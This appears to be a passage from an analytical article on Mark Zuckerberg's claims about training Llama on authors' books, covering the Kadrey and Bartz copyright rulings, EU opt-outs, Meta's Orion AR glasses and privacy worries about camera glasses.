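This history is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's assurance that Meta "just wouldn't use" the work of people who objected. Meta never asked the authors in Kadrey for permission, though they said they would have been open to licensing their books. By suing, they clearly objected to unpaid use. Yet early in 2024, months after they sued, Meta downloaded Anna's Archive, a larger collection that also contained their books, and added the downloaded books to Llama's training data. Meta's position was that it needed no permission. That position may prove legally correct, but it differs from the policy Zuckerberg described to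 Heath.

Meta also can't fully honour a refusal that comes after training. It can leave a book out of the next model, but the current one has already learned from it, and thousands of people may have downloaded Llama by then.

### What the June 2025 ruling decided

On 25 June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the claim that it had broken copyright law by training on the thirteen authors' books. American courts consider four main factors in deciding whether copying is fair use: its purpose, the nature of the original work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Chhabria thought the purpose strongly favoured Meta, because people read novels for entertainment or education but use Llama to edit emails, translate or write code. He called Meta's use of the books highly transformative, but he considered the effect on the market the most important factor.

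The authors argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but neither side's expert could get it to produce more than about 50 words from any of them. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria rejected this as circular, because every fair use deprives the owner of a fee the copier would otherwise have paid.

Chhabria suggested a better argument. A model trained on books can help people produce an endless supply of competing books, which may take sales from human authors even if they copy no sentences. He doubted that this would hurt Agatha Christie, but thought it might stop the next Agatha Christie from selling enough books to keep writing. The authors lost because they had offered almost no evidence of such harm. Chhabria wrote that they had "made the wrong arguments", that his ruling applied only to them, and that it did not establish that Meta's training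 was lawful. He expected authors with better evidence to win many such cases.

Chhabria's argument makes the marginal value of one book much less important. He would judge the harm by comparing a model trained on copyrighted books with one trained on none of them, so an author would not need to show that her own novel had measurably improved Llama. He also accepted that one book might be worth too little to justify a negotiation, but thought developers would want to license large numbers at once, which is close to Vincent's reply to Zuckerberg. Chhabria found Meta's claim that such a market could never develop "hard to believe".

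Two days earlier, another judge in the same court, William Alsup, had taken a different view in Bartz v. Anthropic. He compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which may also lead to more competing books. Chhabria called the analogy inapt because one person with a model can produce far more than a classroom of children. No appeals court has yet decided between the two views in Kadrey. According to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Chhabria decided in July 2026 that the authors must wait to appeal until their case can go to the appeals court with others in a "tidy package".

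### Torrents and newer lawsuits

The Kadrey case continues over how Meta downloaded the books. It used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users receive pieces of a file from one another and, by default, pass on pieces they already have. The authors say Meta therefore distributed pirated books as well as copying them. A Meta engineer wrote a program to stop uploads after each download finished, but apparently not during it. Meta replies that even if it uploaded something, this doesn't prove it uploaded these authors' books.

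Chhabria later let the authors add a claim that Meta had contributed to other people's infringement. MLex reported that on the same day the Supreme Court made such claims harder to win. The authors' next main brief is due on 11 December 2026, and AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists the hearing for 25 February 2027.

According to testimony made public in October 2026 and summarised in PayAuthors' *Meta's torrenting witness, now public* (2026), Meta had no BitTorrent policy until 2025 and no record of who approved the use of LibGen. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026) reported that on 19 October a magistrate judge ordered the company to name everyone who had decided to download or torrent the libraries, and to explain how it had acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that it later deleted. The order also covers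 four related suits, including ones by Entrepreneur Media and Chicken Soup for the Soul.

The authors have a precedent for winning money this way. Alsup held in Bartz that training was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *How Kadrey seeks to become Bartz II* (2025) called it the largest copyright settlement in American history. The settlement came to about $3,000 a book, far more than any plausible estimate of what one book adds to a model. The payment reflected Anthropic's legal risk, so ignoring a creator can sometimes be expensive even when their work has almost no marginal value.

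Some authors want more than that. On the day of the magistrate's order, 231 of them filed four nearly identical suits against Meta, rejecting a class action so that a jury can set damages for each work. Besides the downloads, PayAuthors' *231 authors file four parallel suits against Meta over Llama and Muse* (2026) describes their allegation that in "Project Vellum", from about mid-2025, Meta bought printed books in bulk, scanned them and used them to train its Muse models, paying for one copy of each and no licence. Buying books is better than pirating them, and Alsup had accepted the scanning of purchased books in Bartz, but authors still get no chance to refuse. If the allegation is true, it suggests that Meta found books valuable enough to buy and scan in bulk a year after Zuckerberg's remark.

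Textbook authors have filed a proposed class action over Llama too, according to Law360's *Meta Hit With Textbook Authors' IP Suit Over AI Training*.

### Europe's regulators and the right to object

Just before the exchange about creators, Heath asked Zuckerberg about Europe, where Meta AI was not yet available. Zuckerberg had recently signed an open letter complaining that European rules on training data were unclear. He told Heath that the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, was supposed to give each company a "one-stop shop", a single national regulator that would enforce the law across the EU. Meta's regulator is in Ireland, and he called it "pretty tough" but possible to work with. He complained that regulators in other countries had begun to intervene too, so dozens of them could ask the same questions.

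Zuckerberg had some reason to complain. In June 2024 the privacy group noyb had asked regulators in eleven countries to stop Meta from training on Europeans' public posts. But the Irish regulator asked Meta to delay on behalf of the others, and Meta agreed. At that point the one-stop shop was working much as Zuckerberg said it should, although he didn't like the outcome.

The rules became clearer that December, when the EU's board of data regulators issued an opinion that Ireland had requested. It said that a developer could sometimes train on personal data without consent, if it had a legitimate interest that outweighed people's rights. Meta AI reached 41 European countries in March 2025, at first only as a text assistant. On 27 May Meta began training on adults' public posts and comments in the EU, and on their conversations with Meta AI. Four days earlier, a court in Cologne had refused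 a German consumer group's request for an injunction to stop the training.

Europeans can object through a form, and Meta said it would honour their objections. This is the closest Meta has come to the policy Zuckerberg described, but it was responding to European law. Two weeks before his interview, Meta's privacy director, Melinda Claybaugh, told an Australian Senate inquiry that the company trained on Australian adults' public posts and did not let them opt out. Australians could make their posts private, but they would then lose their public audience, which few professional creators can do without.

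Even in Europe, Meta treats people who don't object as having given permission, so anyone who misses the notice or never finds the form stays in the training data. People who do object can still end up in the data if a friend posts a public photo of them.

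## The Orion glasses and the prediction that glasses will displace phones

Zuckerberg's biggest prediction in the interview was that glasses would become "the next major multibillion-person computing platform", as phones are now. He cited Orion as evidence that Meta could build them.

### How Orion works

Orion consists of glasses, a wristband and a separate computing unit called the "puck", which looks like a large battery pack for a phone. Tiny projectors in the frame shine an image into the lenses. Each lens is a waveguide, which carries the light until microscopic structures turn it towards the eye. The wearer sees the image on top of an ordinary view of the room.

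Road to VR's *Meta Orion Interview Dives Deep Into Details* reported that Orion's projectors emit hundreds of thousands of nits, a unit of brightness, but that only 300 to 400 reach the eye. This is a serious weakness in glasses people are supposed to wear everywhere, because comfortable use outdoors on a bright day would take about 3,000 nits.

Meta made the lenses from silicon carbide, a hard crystal used mainly in electric vehicles. A waveguide holds light only if the light strikes its surface at a shallow enough angle. Silicon carbide bends light more strongly than glass does, so it can hold light from a wider range of angles and show a wider picture. Its refractive index, which measures this bending, is 50 percent higher than that of glass, according to heise online's *Meta Orion*. Orion's 70-degree field of view produces an image 2.8 metres from corner to corner at a distance of two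 metres, compared with 70 centimetres for a 20-degree display.

Seven small cameras and sensors in the frame track the wearer's eyes and hands. They also map the room, so a virtual window stays where the wearer left it. The frame is magnesium, which is light, stiff and good at carrying heat away. Meta's *Orion* explains that the frame still expands slightly in a warm room, but the glasses detect this and correct the image within milliseconds.

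The wearer selects something by looking at it and pinching thumb and index finger together. The wristband detects the electrical signals in the muscles (electromyography), and a small processor turns them into commands. Pinching with the middle finger opens the menu, and a movement like flipping a coin scrolls. Heath reported in *Meta's big tease* that the gestures worked with his hand in his jacket pocket, out of any camera's view.

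The glasses do the time-sensitive calculations, such as tracking the eyes and keeping images in place, and the puck runs the apps. This keeps weight and heat off the wearer's face. But the glasses stop working about 12 feet from the puck, and the battery lasts about two hours. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth About Orion and Reality Labs* (2024), Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described an early demonstration during which his staff kept leaving the room to fetch sodas. He later learned they were putting the cold cans on the puck to stop it from overheating.

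### Why Meta kept it in-house

Zuckerberg told Heath that Orion had taken almost ten years. When Heath asked whether it had cost more than $5 billion, he answered, "Yeah, probably." The glasses weighed 98 grams, under Meta's 100-gram limit. But Heath reported that each unit cost about $10,000 to make, and heise online attributed around 90 percent of that to the display. Meta had expected other companies to start using silicon carbide lenses, which would have made the lenses cheaper, but they didn't. "You can't imagine how horrible the yields are," Bosworth said, meaning that too few of the lenses produced were usable.

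Meta originally planned to ship tens of thousands of pairs of Orion glasses by 2024. Zuckerberg dropped the plan in 2022, while the company was cutting costs, and Meta built about 1,000 pairs for its own developers and for demonstrations. He told Heath that a product would have to be smaller, brighter, sharper and "a lot more affordable". Bosworth told Stratechery that Meta showed Orion anyway because, after years of criticism over the company's spending, he wanted investors and engineers to see that the work was real.

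Orion showed that a wide field of view can fit into something that looks like glasses, but not that Meta can make such glasses at a price people will pay. The planned successor gives up part of what made Orion impressive. Heath reported that it would have no silicon carbide and a somewhat narrower field of view, but a sharper picture and a frame about half as thick.

### Zuckerberg's reasons and his range of glasses

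Zuckerberg traced the project back to Facebook having grown up at the same time as the smartphone. By 2012 or 2014, he said, it was too late for the company to shape phones "in a meaningful way". Apple and Google shaped them instead, and they still control the stores where people get Meta's apps. This explains why Meta wants a new kind of computer, but not why anyone else would buy one.

Zuckerberg argued that, for users, glasses are the best device for AI because an assistant in them can see what the wearer sees, hear what the wearer hears and answer quietly in the wearer's ear. He had expected holograms to arrive first, but AI became useful while holograms were still too expensive to sell, which he called "an interesting twist of fate".

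That changed Zuckerberg's plans. He had thought of simple glasses as a step towards holograms, but by 2024 he expected to sell both permanently, as part of a range. The simplest glasses, from $300, had a camera and speakers but no display. The next level would add a small display with a field of view of 20 or 30 degrees, enough for messages and directions but not for virtual ping-pong. The most advanced glasses would show full holograms. Each level would cost more than the last and be harder to keep small.

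This part of his forecast has held up well. In September 2025 Meta launched the $799 Ray-Ban Display, which has a small screen in the right lens and comes with a wristband developed from Orion's. Heath had reported a year earlier that such a product was coming.

### Will people who wear glasses switch?

Between one and two billion people wear glasses every day, and Zuckerberg predicted in 2024 that they would all "pretty quickly" upgrade to smart ones over the next decade. He repeated the prediction on 23 June 2026 in a live interview for the magazine Complex, which CEOInterviews.AI's *Mark Zuckerberg on AI's Job Impact, Government Regulation* (2026) transcribes in part. He compared smart glasses to the first smartphones, when it seemed clear that every flip phone would be gone in five years. He saw no reason why any glasses would lack smart functions five years after the interview, which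 moved his deadline from 2034 to 2031.

Sales of Meta's glasses are growing fast from a low base. Zuckerberg said on an earnings call in January 2026 that they had tripled within a year (Lake, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg takes business calls on a jet ski*). In June Meta said it had sold "millions of units" over five years. Even ten million pairs would be only one for every 100 to 200 people who wear glasses. Sales could make up a hundredfold gap in under five years if they kept tripling, but very few products grow that fast for so long.

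The comparison to flip phones also makes the switch to smart glasses look easier than it is. People who bought a smartphone were already used to charging a phone and carrying it everywhere. Someone who replaces ordinary glasses with smart glasses has to start charging them, and other people may wonder whether they are being filmed. Smart glasses have to be useful enough to make up for both drawbacks.

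EssilorLuxottica, the European company that owns Ray-Ban, has been essential to the sales so far. Its head of wearables started the partnership by sending Zuckerberg an unsolicited email. In 2024 Zuckerberg hoped the company would do for Europe what Samsung had done for phone-making in Korea, and said Meta might buy a small, "symbolic" stake. Meta reportedly bought just under 3 percent in July 2025 for about €3 billion.

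The partners are now testing whether the glasses will sell without a famous eyewear brand. In June 2026, Meta introduced a line under its own name, starting at $299 (Meta, 2026). Pero considered this a bold choice because many people are uncomfortable with Meta, while most are fine with Ray-Ban (*Meta Thinks 'Social Learning' Can Fix Smart Glasses' Privacy Problems*, 2026).

Reality Labs, the Meta division that makes its glasses and headsets, also lost $19.2 billion in 2025, nearly four times the figure Heath suggested for ten years of Orion. To cover that loss with ten million pairs of glasses, Meta would have to earn an extra $1,920 on each, more than twice the price of a Ray-Ban Display. Zuckerberg argues that Meta builds things for billions of people first and makes money from them later. That worked for Facebook, where an additional user cost almost nothing, but each additional pair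 of glasses has to be manufactured.

### Will people leave their phones at home?

Zuckerberg was more careful than The Verge's headline about glasses replacing the phone. He compared the shift to the earlier one from computers to phones, when people kept both, and said that one day ten years from now, "you're not even going to need to bring your phone with you". Some people have since overstated his claims. The AI Corner, a newsletter, reported his June 2026 remarks as a prediction that glasses would replace phones as the main device in five years, but in the passage it quoted, he said only what glasses would be able to do.

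Zuckerberg's ten-year prediction runs until 2034, and there is little sign yet of glasses displacing phones. The Ray-Ban Display still works alongside a phone. Orion doesn't need one, but its wearer has to carry the puck instead. Apple's customers already carry a powerful computer, the iPhone, and Bosworth worried that Apple would make its own glasses work with it in ways that it doesn't allow Meta and other competitors to match.

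Phones have also benefited from AI, as Zuckerberg predicted in the same interview. According to *Meta announces new lightweight virtual reality glasses to one-up Apple's Vision Pro* (Herrera, 2026), the app for Meta's AI agent Muse went to number one in Apple's US App Store when it launched in September 2026. Meta's new assistant was therefore reaching people through phones, which glasses are supposed to displace, and through a store that Apple controls.

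### Orion's successor

Meta had planned a second version of Orion, which Zuckerberg expected to be the first it sold. He gave Heath no date, but Bosworth told Stratechery that Meta was aiming for the next three to five years, or 2027 to 2029. Executives told Heath to expect a price similar to that of a phone or laptop.

It did not appear at Connect 2026. Herrera reported that Meta showed an updated Ray-Ban Display, a keychain device for talking to Muse, and virtual reality glasses that will cost $1,299 and ship in spring 2027. The virtual reality glasses draw on Orion. Horaczek (2026) explained in *Meta's new $1,300 VR Glasses* that they weigh about 100 grams because Meta moved the processor and battery into a pocket puck. But they are for films, games and work on virtual screens, not for walking down the street.

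Meta isn't behind Bosworth's schedule, but the target has become harder to meet. In June 2026 Zuckerberg called the wide-view prototype "magical" but said glasses comfortable enough to wear all day should weigh about 50 grams, roughly half Orion's weight.

Competitors haven't overtaken Meta. Snap released new glasses in June 2026, and people online mocked their price and bulk, according to IT之家's *扎克伯格谈Meta AI智能眼镜* (2026). Google and Samsung are in the market too. Apple has delayed its glasses because of privacy concerns, according to Hall's *Apple delays smart glasses over privacy fears, launch expected in 2027* (2026). Meta hasn't resolved those concerns either.

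### Cameras, bystanders and who sets the rules

When Heath closed by asking about responsibility, Zuckerberg talked about holograms and left the rules to each country. Almost nobody sees virtual signs on real buildings yet, but those rules will matter if millions of people start to.

The arguments since then have been about cameras, which even the $300 glasses had. They follow from Zuckerberg's best argument for the product, because an assistant that sees what the wearer sees also sees everyone in front of the wearer. Within weeks of the interview, two Harvard students connected a pair of Ray-Ban Metas to face-search software and used them to find strangers' names and addresses. At about the same time, Meta confirmed that it could train its AI on any picture that wearers in the United States or Canada asked Meta AI to analyse. Wearers can at least read the terms, but passers-by in the pictures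 haven't agreed to anything and can hardly object to the use of photographs they don't know exist.

A light on the frame shows when the camera is recording, but it will be less helpful if the glasses stay on all day, as Meta wants, because a light that never goes off can't warn anyone. In 2024 Bosworth described a test of glasses with always-on sensors, which would let a wearer ask later which colour of couch they had picked in a meeting. Zuckerberg said in June 2026 that he expected people to go from half an hour of always-on AI to a whole day of it.

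Some places already have effective rules against recording. In February 2026 a judge threatened to hold members of Zuckerberg's entourage in contempt for wearing the glasses in a courtroom that banned recording. Streets and cafés mostly have no one to enforce such rules, and Pero reported that Bosworth expects public opinion to decide what is acceptable there. People worked out manners for phone cameras in roughly the same way, but someone holding up a phone is easier to notice than someone recording with glasses.

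Public opinion has begun to turn against the glasses. *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them* (Bell, 2026) reported in July that online criticism was affecting whether owners wore the glasses. *From smart glasses to AI pins* (Reuters, 2026) warned in September that privacy fears could slow the spread of AI devices.

At Connect that month Meta introduced Ray-Bans with no camera. Stern (2026), in *Exclusive Mark Zuckerberg interview*, spent much of her conversation with Zuckerberg on trust, because his plans would give Meta access to so much of people's private lives. Heer (2026), in *‘Mark’*, noticed that he avoided saying whether privacy worries had led to the new model, and answered as though she had asked about criticism from the previous two months. The new model should reassure bystanders, but it weakens much of his case for glasses. He had said in June that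 glasses were better than earbuds because they can see as well as listen and talk.
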